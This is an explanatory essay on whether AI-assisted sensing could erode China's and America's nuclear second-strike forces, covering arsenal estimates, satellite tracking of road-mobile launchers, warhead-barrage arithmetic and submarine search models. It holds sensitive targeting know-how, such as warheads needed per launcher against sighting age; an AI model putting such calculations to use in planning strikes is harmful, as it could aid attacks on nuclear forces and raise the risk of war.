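# AI, second-strike assurance and the risk of nuclear war between the United States and China

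## Second strikes and the two arsenals

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and China since 1964. Each government expects that a nuclear attack on the other's homeland would bring destruction on its own, whoever fired first.

That expectation depends on weapons surviving the attack. If the United States could destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon in one attack, China could not carry out a threat to retaliate, and leaders in both countries would know this beforehand. A thousand warheads would therefore deter less than a much smaller force that the enemy cannot find.

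### How retaliation deters

A *first strike* is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons. Strategists usually mean one intended to disarm the enemy, such as American nuclear warheads hitting China's missile silos during a conventional war. A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack, such as China firing a missile at Los Angeles from a truck that the American warheads missed. *Survivability* is the share of a force that its owner can expect to be able to use after an attack. If 20 out of 100 launchers would still be usable, survivability is 20%.

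*Counterforce* means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A strike on a missile silo in the Gansu desert would be counterforce, unlike a strike on Shanghai. Governments that plan for counterforce often justify it as *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm an enemy could do in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting its weapons. A president who thought nuclear war had become unavoidable might order strikes on missile bases so that ten warheads reached American cities instead of a hundred. But the rival has no good way to tell a force built to limit damage from one built to disarm it, since both would use the same accurate missiles.

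*Mutual vulnerability* is the condition in which each state can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached it by the 1970s, when each had too many missiles in silos and at sea for a first strike to prevent retaliation. *Crisis stability*, a narrower idea, is the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis. Two countries that kept all their warheads on submarines nobody could find would have it, because neither would gain by striking first.

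Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. This gives leaders with missiles in silos a reason to fire them before those warheads arrive.

According to this theory, *second-strike assurance* keeps the peace. This is a state's confidence, shared by its rival, that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and reach their targets to do unacceptable damage. If Beijing trusts its force but Washington thinks it could destroy that force, an American president might gamble on a first strike. If Washington knows it could never disarm China but Beijing fears that it could, Chinese leaders might hurry to fire in a crisis. American restraint would not prevent this, because Beijing would not believe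 in it.

### Three ways to defeat a second strike

An attacker can destroy the weapons before they leave, stop the order to fire, or intercept what the victim fires.

Destroying the weapons depends mostly on finding them. Silos are fixed and their locations are known, so the attacker needs only accuracy and enough warheads. Missile trucks and submarines can be anywhere within a large area, so the attacker has to know where they are when the warheads arrive. An attacker can also stop the launch order by killing the leaders who can give it, cutting the communications that carry it, or corrupting the computers that handle it. A crew with an intact missile is no threat until it receives a valid order. Missile defences such as Golden Dome, the shield that the United States plans to build, are meant to intercept missiles that have been launched.

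The three combine by multiplication. Take an invented force of 200 warheads that can reach the enemy's homeland. Suppose that 20% would survive the attack, that 80% of the surviving crews would receive the order, and that 75% of what they fired would get past the defences:

200 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 24 warheads arriving

An attacker who halves any one of those percentages cuts the retaliation to 12 warheads, and halving all three cuts it to 3, so moderate progress on several fronts can do as much as a breakthrough on one. But 3 warheads could still destroy the centres of three cities. Deterrence has always relied heavily on uncertainty as well, and the attacker cannot know in advance that the number will be 3 and not 15.

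AI could help an attacker with all of this. Finding a truck or a submarine means picking a faint signal out of huge volumes of radar, photographic and acoustic data, which machine learning can sort much faster than human analysts can. AI that finds software flaws could help an attacker break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. AI that speeds up weapons research could bring better sensors, missiles and interceptors into service sooner, on a schedule that neither government can predict. The defender can use the same tools to hide its launchers, repair its networks and design decoys, so the net effect is unclear. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has so far mainly done support work in nuclear command systems, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, though every nuclear-armed state keeps the details secret.

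### The two forces in 2026

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in mid-2026, by the estimate of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. This is the July edition of the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The SIPRI yearbook gives the same figure for January, up from 600 a year earlier, and puts the American stockpile at about 3,700, six times as large. (The American figure leaves out another 1,342 retired warheads that await dismantling.)

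Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead both counts of Chinese warheads, so the match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent. The Pentagon's own estimate put the total in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024, but the Pentagon does not publish the intelligence behind it. Kristensen and colleagues could reach a number that high only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. China has never disclosed a total.

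The table below compares the two arsenals. The American numbers come from Kristensen and Korda and the Chinese ones from Kristensen and colleagues. The warhead counts by type include warheads in storage.

| Type | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 400 missiles; 800 warheads | 343 silos, many of them probably empty; about 221 warheads |
| Mobile launchers, intercontinental range | None | 132 launchers; about 188 warheads |
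| Mobile launchers, intermediate range | None | 300 launchers; about 100 warheads |
| Missile submarines | 14 submarines; 1,895 warheads | 6 submarines; 72 warheads |
| Long-range bombers | 65 aircraft; 805 warheads | 20 aircraft; 20 warheads |
| Bombs for fighter aircraft | 200 warheads | None |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | None | About 19 warheads |
| **Total stockpile** | **About 3,700** | **About 620** |
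| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | About 1,770 | Perhaps 34 |

Submarines account for just over half of the American stockpile, with about 970 of their 1,895 warheads on board at any time, while China assigns 82% of its warheads to land-based missiles. A reliable way to track missile trucks would therefore leave the American arsenal unaffected but could deprive China of much of its ability to retaliate. Reliable tracking of submarines would threaten both countries, though the United States has far more warheads to lose.

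China's silos are the newest part of its force. Since 2020 it has been building 320 of them in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They are about three kilometres apart and are designed for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. The Pentagon believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images from several companies and saw no widespread loading. China may have loaded the missiles unobserved, or there may be fewer than the Pentagon thinks.

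The mobile launchers are large trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile, and China keeps many of them in tunnels. The intercontinental missiles they carry can reach most or all of the continental United States. The intermediate-range launchers carry the DF-26, which can reach Guam but not Hawaii or the US mainland, and most of these launchers probably have only conventional missions.

China's six ballistic missile submarines carry 12 missiles each and share a base on Hainan. At least one is at sea much of the time. Their newest missile can hit the northwestern United States from China's northern waters but cannot reach the US mainland from the South China Sea, where Hainan lies. Bombers matter least to China's second strike because they lack intercontinental range and only one unit is publicly known to have a nuclear mission.

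The United States keeps its nuclear weapons much closer to ready for use than China does. Each of its 400 Minuteman III missiles is in a silo with a warhead mounted, and twelve of its fourteen submarines normally have missiles assigned. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles, under the control of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on what American officials have told the researchers privately about submarine patrols, and Kristensen and Korda consider it very uncertain.

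Kristensen and colleagues think there is little danger of a surprise attack catching China with its warheads still in storage, because a nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of rising tension or a conventional war, which would give crews time to fit the warheads. They also judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, given how widely it has spread its launchers through tunnels in mountainous country. That judgement is the natural starting point for any argument about AI, because it depends on the launchers being hard to find, and better sensors and faster analysis would make them easier to find. It also includes no estimate of how many missiles China could still launch.

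### How fast China's force is growing

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reported that the department's annual assessment repeated this forecast but also noted that production had slowed. The slowdown is hard to reconcile with the forecast. China added about 20 warheads in 2025, according to SIPRI's figures, and would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year from now on to pass 1,000 by 2030.

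China probably has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, and it has more silos than missiles to put in them. But Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon's forecast of China's arsenal simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line, and such forecasts have a poor record. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number at a little over 200. In 2022 the Pentagon forecast 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its last three reports have omitted that forecast.

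Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile. But the expansion still changes what a first strike on China would require, because American planners have traditionally targeted an enemy's nuclear forces and each new silo might hold a missile. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, links the expansion to Chinese leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is.

### What each side has declared

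China promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". It has made essentially the same promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and the Foreign Ministry reaffirmed it in a white paper in November 2025. China also promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and to keep its force at the minimum that its security requires, though it has never defined that minimum.

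China's official account of how its nuclear force would behave fits its no-first-use pledge. In an April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the Chinese government described a moderate level of alert in normal times, a higher one on the Central Military Commission's order if the country came under nuclear threat, and a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. Storing warheads apart from missiles also fits the pledge, since a state that planned to strike first would have little reason to do so. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. That would be hard to combine with separate storage, though China would still be responding to what it believed was an attack.

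American officials doubt, with some reason, that China's no-first-use pledge would hold in every case. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from its policy, and they expect its threshold for nuclear use to be high. Such a pledge can't be verified, so it is useful to American planners mainly because of the visible practices that go with it, such as storing warheads apart from missiles.

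The United States has made no such pledge. The Biden administration considered one for its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review but rejected it, partly because allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear weapons to deter conventional as well as nuclear attacks. The review reserved nuclear use for extreme circumstances, in defence of the vital interests of the United States or its allies and partners. The second Trump administration issued no posture review in 2025. By October 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing strategy with the aim of giving the president more nuclear options in regional conflicts, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026). Because stated American policy allows for a first strike, Chinese planners have to allow for one too, however unlikely it may be.

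### The end of New START

No treaty limits the US or Chinese arsenal. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) warned a month earlier that the expiry would leave Washington and Moscow without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

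The treaty limited the American force that China worries about, but not China's own build-up, because China was never a party. The United States holds about 1,830 long-range warheads in storage, roughly three times China's entire stockpile, and already has much of the capacity to carry them. Half of the Minuteman missiles can carry up to three warheads but now carry one each. Submarine missiles can carry eight but carry four or five on average. Kristensen and Korda think the Trump administration might load more. The public also no longer gets the data that Washington and Moscow declared under the treaty, so outsiders would find it harder to tell how many warheads had been added.

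### Why Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the two countries because it is the only dispute in which both might accept very large losses. China regards the self-governing island as part of its territory and has threatened to take it by force, as AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) recounts. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island arms and has long left open whether it would fight. China's disputes with Japan and the Philippines, which are US treaty allies, mostly concern uninhabited islands and reefs, and a Chinese leader could lose one of those disputes and stay in office.

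In their threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies found no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. The assessment, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) summarises, added that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would be extremely hard and could well fail. Many people in Washington have read 2027 as a date for an invasion because Xi has told his forces to be ready to seize Taiwan by then.

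That last point makes a deliberate invasion less likely, but it also means that a war might go badly for China, and the Pentagon expects Beijing to consider using nuclear weapons in that case. Kristensen and colleagues also identify a clash over Taiwan as a situation in which both countries appear to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. The fighting would also involve missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can reach American bases on Guam. American officers who saw crews preparing to fire one might not be able to tell which kind of warhead it carried.

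## Judging whether road-mobile missiles can be found

China's 132 road-mobile intercontinental missile launchers have almost no protection against a nuclear weapon, so they depend on staying hidden. To destroy one, the United States would have to succeed at every step: detecting a vehicle, identifying it as a launcher, tracking it continuously, and hitting it before it moved too far.

AI greatly speeds up some parts of finding and striking road-mobile missiles but has little effect on the rest. Software can recognise vehicles in images, combine reports from different sensors and predict which road a driver will take. It cannot detect a truck inside a tunnel or shorten the roughly 14 minutes that a submarine-launched missile needs to fly 4,000 kilometres.

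### Detecting and identifying a launcher

Photographic satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report that both conditions hold over land only about 30% of the time. Using a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that satellites could have photographed all four at once less than 1% of the time. They think even continuous photography from orbit should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

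Radar works at night and through cloud. Imaging radar builds a detailed picture from echoes that the satellite collects as it moves, which suits parked vehicles. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the frequency shift of their echo, so a moving truck stands out from the ground but cannot be detected this way once it stops. The United States has flown moving-target radars on aircraft since 1991, but those aircraft cannot fly over China in peacetime and would have to survive Chinese air defences in a war. Satellites avoid both problems but are much farther from the truck. They also travel at nearly seven kilometres a second, so their own motion shifts the echo's frequency far more than the truck's motion does.

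AI has the most to offer in the next step, which is working out which of the vehicles are launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this case in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. Winter-Levy thought AI might cut the area that an attacker had to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude.

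The strategist Paul Bracken is more alarmed than either of them. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), he expects a large breakthrough from combining drone video, phone locations, security cameras, hacked computers and informers, but none from any single sensor. AI would direct the search and pass targets to the weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) uses Uber as a model for predicting routes. Uber sends cars to the parts of a city that it expects to be busy, and a seeker could similarly send sensors to the areas where launchers were most likely to be.

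The comparison with Uber makes mobile missiles seem easier to find than they are, because missile crews try to avoid detection, while Uber's passengers want a car to find them. Uber can also learn from records of millions of journeys. Bracken points out that no country has ever sent its whole mobile force out of its peacetime bases. Any software that predicted where Chinese crews would go in a war would therefore have to learn from peacetime exercises.

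Launchers are also so rare that even very accurate software would raise mostly false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a program that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers. There might be a million other vehicles on the roads for each launcher, so the program could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker who could not rule out the false targets would have to use most of its warheads on ordinary lorries.

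An American test suggests another difficulty. The Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. It was right 25% of the time, while its own output put the success rate at 90%. News of this test came out in 2021 and image recognition has improved enormously since, so the 25% is a poor guide to current systems. (Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 warning that the cost of computing would make further progress in deep learning unsustainable, and progress has plainly continued.)

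The concern about false confidence is harder to dismiss. China has good reason to keep its best camouflage and decoys out of peacetime exercises, so American software would first be used against them in wartime. Chinese engineers could also design camouflage to defeat the software. Researchers have repeatedly fooled image-recognition programs without seeing how they worked. They trained a substitute program on the same task and found small changes to a picture that fooled both.

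### How old a sighting can be

Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to cover every place the launcher could have reached. He used the example of the DF-31, China's new truck-mounted intercontinental missile at the time.

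The calculation starts with an American submarine that fires from 4,000 kilometres away, which gives a flight time of 14 minutes, or 0.23 hours. A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 9.2 kilometres in that time, so when the warheads arrive it is somewhere inside a circle of that radius. It also has to be on a road. China had on average 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, which puts about 45 kilometres of road inside the circle. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away and so clears 5.75 kilometres of road. Dividing 45 by 5.75 gives 8 warheads:

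warheads = 0.17 × π × (speed × time)² ÷ 5.75

Where the roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the entire circle, Li's figure rises to 16, so the published result is 8 to 16 warheads per launcher at 40 km/h.

The number of warheads an attacker needs rises with the square of the distance a missile can travel, so doubling either the missile's speed or the time it has to move quadruples the number. The attacker needs 2 to 4 warheads if the missile moves at 20 km/h and 40 to 80 if it moves at 90 km/h, though Li thought the higher speed would be technically difficult for a road-mobile missile.

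The time in the formula starts when the attacker last knew the launcher's position, which Li assumed was the moment of firing. If the sighting is an hour old at firing, the launcher has had 1.23 hours to drive and could be anywhere within 49 kilometres of that position. That circle contains nearly 1,300 kilometres of road, and the lower figure rises from 8 warheads to about 225. Li published only the top row of the table below, and the other rows apply the same formula to older sightings.

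| Age of the sighting when the missile is fired | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 23 | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 79 | 162 |
| 1 hour | 225 | 460 |

Fresh information therefore helps an attacker far more than extra warheads. Cutting the age of a sighting from an hour to ten minutes reduces the number of warheads needed by about 90%. To get the same benefit from more weapons, the United States would need roughly ten times as many. The sighting keeps aging while computers process the image, a president decides, and the order travels to a submarine, so even a perfect sensor would not put the attacker in the top row.

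Predicting routes is of limited help. If software could rule out three-quarters of the roads in the circle, the number of warheads needed to cover an hour-old location would fall from 225 to 56, which is still a great many for one truck. The prediction would also have to be right, since a launcher on an excluded road would escape.

The formula is crude. Roads bend, so a launcher would rarely reach the edge of the circle, and a crew that stopped to hide would cover even less ground. But Li's road density comes from a survey published in 2002, and China has built many roads since, which moves the answer towards the right-hand column. The formula also leaves out tunnels.

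Li concluded that the United States would have enough warheads to destroy China's mobile missiles if it could locate them, but assumed that China would have only 20. Firing 8 warheads at each of today's 132 launchers would take about 1,060 warheads, and firing 16 at each would take about 2,110. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads and would need some of those for China's silos. China's build-up has therefore made a barrage much less attractive, even for an attacker that knows every launcher's location at the moment of firing.

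### Keeping track from orbit

An attacker who wanted sightings of every launcher that were only minutes old would have to watch them all almost continuously. The United States has wanted to do this from space since the 1990s. Discoverer II, a plan for 24 radar satellites, was meant to follow important mobile targets from "birth-to-death", but Congress ended it in 2000 over doubts about its cost and schedule. The Congressional Budget Office later examined four designs for a successor. The most capable had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years, as Fetter and Sankaran recount. It would have observed a fairly fast vehicle no more than 67% of the time. Covering an area with detailed images 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

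Li modelled a similar system of 21 satellites, each of which would watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next one took over, and found many ways for a truck-mounted launcher to go undetected. On a street with three-storey buildings close to one side, the radar had less than a one in four chance of seeing the launcher. Steep hills gave similar protection, and trees on both sides of a road hid the launcher almost completely. A launcher driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight shows almost no frequency shift, so the radar can lose it for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to travel 200 to 560 metres. This happens at almost every turn. On an empty road the radar would pick the launcher up again, but at a busy junction it could not tell which of several vehicles it had been following.

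A flat-sided metal cover would make the truck harder to detect by deflecting the radar beam away from the satellite. Li calculated that the United States would need 50 satellites to keep the same coverage if such a cover reduced the truck's apparent size to radar from 10 square metres to 2, and 200 satellites if it reduced it to 0.2.

Thomas MacDonald tested the idea with much more elaborate simulations in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis that MIT accepted in 2021. The thesis estimates how often different satellite constellations would detect launchers by running the simulation many times with random variations (the Monte Carlo method). A further model tracks the seeker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's position, and another plans the attack by covering the uncertain area with tiles. MacDonald then simulated attacks on two adversaries with forces based on real arsenals, one about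 as strong as the attacker and one weaker. Good enough tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

The thesis also found that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat such a system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully undermine mobile missiles. MacDonald (2023) went further in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, arguing that other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. MacDonald argued that simple changes in how crews operate would keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could do so into the near future.

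The cost estimate is more out of date than the finding about countermeasures. A few hundred billion dollars for 50 satellites comes to several billion each, whereas Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds small imaging-radar satellites for $5–10 million apiece. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the radars in the Congressional Budget Office's study, but hundreds or thousands of them could keep the Earth's surface under constant watch.

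The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs America's spy satellites, has since put a very large constellation into orbit. The first satellites launched in 2024, and by December 2025 there were nearly 200, carrying a mix of communications, imaging and other equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The agency's deputy director, Christopher Povak, called them a foundation for a moving-target system that was still in development. He also said the time between collecting data and delivering it had fallen from hours to less than ten minutes, and should eventually fall to seconds. If that holds for images of trucks, it removes one of the largest delays in Li's formula.

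In April 2026, the National Reconnaissance Office published *NRO's proliferated architecture exceeding expectations, PDDNRO tells Space Symposium*, in which another senior official said that AI was helping to direct the satellites and that the agency was "making it harder for adversaries to hide". A month later, Machi (2026) reported in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that the constellation had grown to hundreds of satellites and was now supporting moving-target tracking (GMTI).

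Hundreds of satellites is several times what MacDonald thought necessary, but the comparison proves little because the agency has not said how many of them carry radar, how powerful the radars are, how slow a truck they can detect or how long they can follow one. Povak declined to say how many satellites full capability would require. If 200 satellites each carried a radar no better than ICEYE's, together they would survey about as much ground as two of the large radars that the Congressional Budget Office studied, though the actual radars may well be better.

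The agency's own statistics are hard to interpret too. In December 2025 Povak said the constellation had produced more than 160,000 images and other collections so far, but the following April the agency claimed more than 400,000 for 2025 alone. The two figures presumably cover different things. The announcements do establish that the United States is building a moving-target system and that the number of satellites is no longer the obstacle it was in 2007 or 2021.

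### Hiding, and how a seeker can respond

Better satellites have made some old ways of hiding missile launchers less useful. Moving at night or under thick cloud hides a launcher from cameras but not from radar. Trees, hills and buildings still block radar, although a larger constellation can view the same road from several angles at once, so at least one satellite is more likely to have a clear view. Netting over a road hides the traffic below, particularly if it contains metal mesh, and a tunnel hides a truck from every kind of satellite. A country searching for launchers can watch the tunnel's exits, but it has to do so constantly and at every tunnel that might hold one.

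Decoys add to the number of vehicles that the seeker must follow and perhaps attack. Disguise may work even better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would have looked from the outside exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite photographs, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads. The DF-31 was not disguised in that way, but Li estimated that it was just small and light enough for ordinary Chinese roads.

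Launchers also have to communicate, and a group of satellites can locate a launcher's radio by comparing the signals each satellite receives. Crews can make this harder by keeping transmissions very short or using land lines. Fetter and Sankaran think it would also be fairly simple and cheap to set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, with AI generating convincing traffic. In a crisis, China could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. A constellation of hundreds would be hard to disable, since the United States could keep launching replacements, and Lalwani noted that such an attack would be highly provocative.

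Evidence from past wars favours the side hiding the missiles. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Air Force, found that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had worked in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo, especially for long-range mobile missiles. That evidence predates modern AI and large satellite constellations. But it comes from wars in which the searching side could fly over the territory for weeks and learn from its mistakes, which a disarming nuclear attack would not allow. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the Patriot missile defence system failed at first because incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused it, and engineers needed eleven software changes to get it working. An American attack on China's launchers would have to succeed against nearly all of them the first time.

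Li and MacDonald's reassuring studies modelled only satellites, whereas Bracken's argument also rests on phones, cameras, hacked computers and informers. Netting cannot stop a soldier from selling the unit's route or a logistics computer from recording its fuel deliveries. No public study has measured how well these sources would work together, and whatever the American and Chinese governments know about it is secret. On the public evidence, launchers that have left their bases and have competent crews are probably still safe from an attack meant to destroy them all, but this conclusion is much less certain for the other sources than for satellites.

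### Launchers that have not left their bases

Concealment on the road protects China's force only to the extent that launchers leave their garrisons in time. A garrison is as fixed a target as a silo, and crews would have little chance of getting clear in 14 minutes, even if warned at once. The number of launchers out of garrison on a normal day is not public.

Moving the launchers out of their bases also carries risks. Satellites that cannot follow trucks for days may still be able to spot crews preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could create a brief opportunity for a pre-emptive attack, if American leaders believed that war was imminent and that the launchers would soon be out of reach. Bracken regards full dispersal as an extraordinary step that would make any crisis far more dangerous, partly because the other side could interpret it as preparation to fire.

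Li proposed occasionally moving a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, without warheads, choosing the weather and the route. Small vehicles would bring the warheads later if China needed them. This avoids alarming anyone but leaves many launchers in garrison, and those in hiding could not retaliate until their warheads arrived. Chinese practice may once have been even slower. In an exercise that the state news agency Xinhua described in the early 2000s, the surviving launchers set out only after a nuclear attack, received their warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Li thought that waiting until after an attack to move the launchers was far too late.

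American claims about tracking could also do harm whether or not they were true. Li warned that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States could follow their missile trucks, they might start sending the trucks out with warheads already mounted.

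## Judging whether missile submarines can be found

A missile submarine on patrol is harder to find than a missile truck, and American submarines are the hardest to find. China's six are noisier and have less water to hide in. Even so, in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a Brookings Institution researcher who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects both fleets to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. He argues that new sensors and drones will help the country protecting submarines more than the country hunting them.

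### Why the sea hides submarines

The radar satellites that might follow a truck cannot detect a submarine in deep water. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves very quickly, and a radar beam gets no further than the surface. Light travels further but still fades within a few hundred metres. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and every nuclear submarine makes some with its pumps, turbines and propeller.

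Navies have therefore put most of their effort into making submarines quieter. They mount machinery so that little vibration reaches the hull, and they redesign propellers. Meanwhile, the sea has become louder, and shipping noise along China's coast has been doubling every decade. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

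### Sonar, and what AI adds to it

Passive sonar only listens, so it does not give the listener away, but its range varies widely. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, which runs between Japanese islands and links the East China Sea to the Pacific. The study estimated that an American ship towing a string of underwater microphones would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. A long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90 kilometres. Off Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further factor of 100 to 1,000.

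Sonar software has to classify faint sounds as submarines or background noise thousands of times an hour. Making it more sensitive reduces the number of submarines it misses but can overwhelm operators with false alarms. Machine learning can make the classification more accurate. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez called the improvement evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

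AI can improve submarine detection only to a limited extent because it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Published neural networks still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise, and the best results come from combining them with conventional models of how sound moves through water. The software that joins separate detections into a track loses the real submarine once false alarms are dense enough, however much computing power it has.

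Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so being quiet does not protect a submarine from it. Navies have come to rely on it more as submarines have become quieter. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives its crew time to turn away. In the Yellow Sea, between China and Korea, one type of active sonar detects submarines at only about 3.5 to 5 kilometres. Active sonar suits a country defending its own waters, which does not mind revealing where its transmitters are.

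### Magnetic fields, lasers and wakes

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 kilometres, which is still a very short range in an ocean. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so the signal at 6 kilometres is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre, and magnetic decoys could easily fool a sensor sensitive enough to detect it.

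Some analysts worry that lasers on satellites could find submarines, because Chinese scientists described their planned ocean-research mission, Guanlan, as a step towards a "transparent ocean". A satellite would pass over a hull 10 metres wide in little more than a thousandth of a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit the hull three times. Clouds block the laser, and they cover an average of 50% to 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Any other object 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

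A moving submarine also leaves turbulence and slight temperature changes behind it, which sometimes reach the surface and alter the waves enough for a radar satellite to detect. American and Soviet scientists have studied this since the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation cited by Stefanick, the chance of detection fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. Machine learning might pick out fainter patterns, but it would also produce more false alarms from natural currents and the wakes of ships.

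Sensors in the water can get much closer to a wake. A Soviet attack submarine once followed an American missile submarine for six days, according to Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), which describes a declassified CIA report on Soviet non-sonar tracking methods. This is the best reason not to treat American submarines as invulnerable. But wake sensors mainly help a hunter follow a submarine it has already found.

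### How many searchers it would take

Stefanick estimates how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five Chinese missile submarines. The Chinese boats could be anywhere in about 3 million square kilometres of the South China, East China and Yellow Seas and the Bohai, the shallow gulf east of Beijing. Each American boat moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour:

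3,000,000 ÷ (200 × 24 × 10) = about 63 days

That is enough only if the Chinese submarines stay still. If they move, they can slip into water that the Americans have already searched, and the chance of finding any one of them after *t* days becomes:

1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of finding a given submarine reaches 95% after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10% after 60 days and still only 77% after 180. These figures overstate the American chances, because they assume that there are no false alarms or Chinese defences and that the United States knows which region each submarine is in.

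The table shows how many searchers would be needed for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine within 30 days, calculated with the same formula. The right-hand column assumes that American submarines have ten times as much ocean to hide in, which is roughly Stefanick's comparison.

| Distance at which a searcher detects the submarine | China's home waters (3 million km²) | US patrol areas (30 million km²) |
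|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 21 | 210 |
| 10 km | 63 | 625 |
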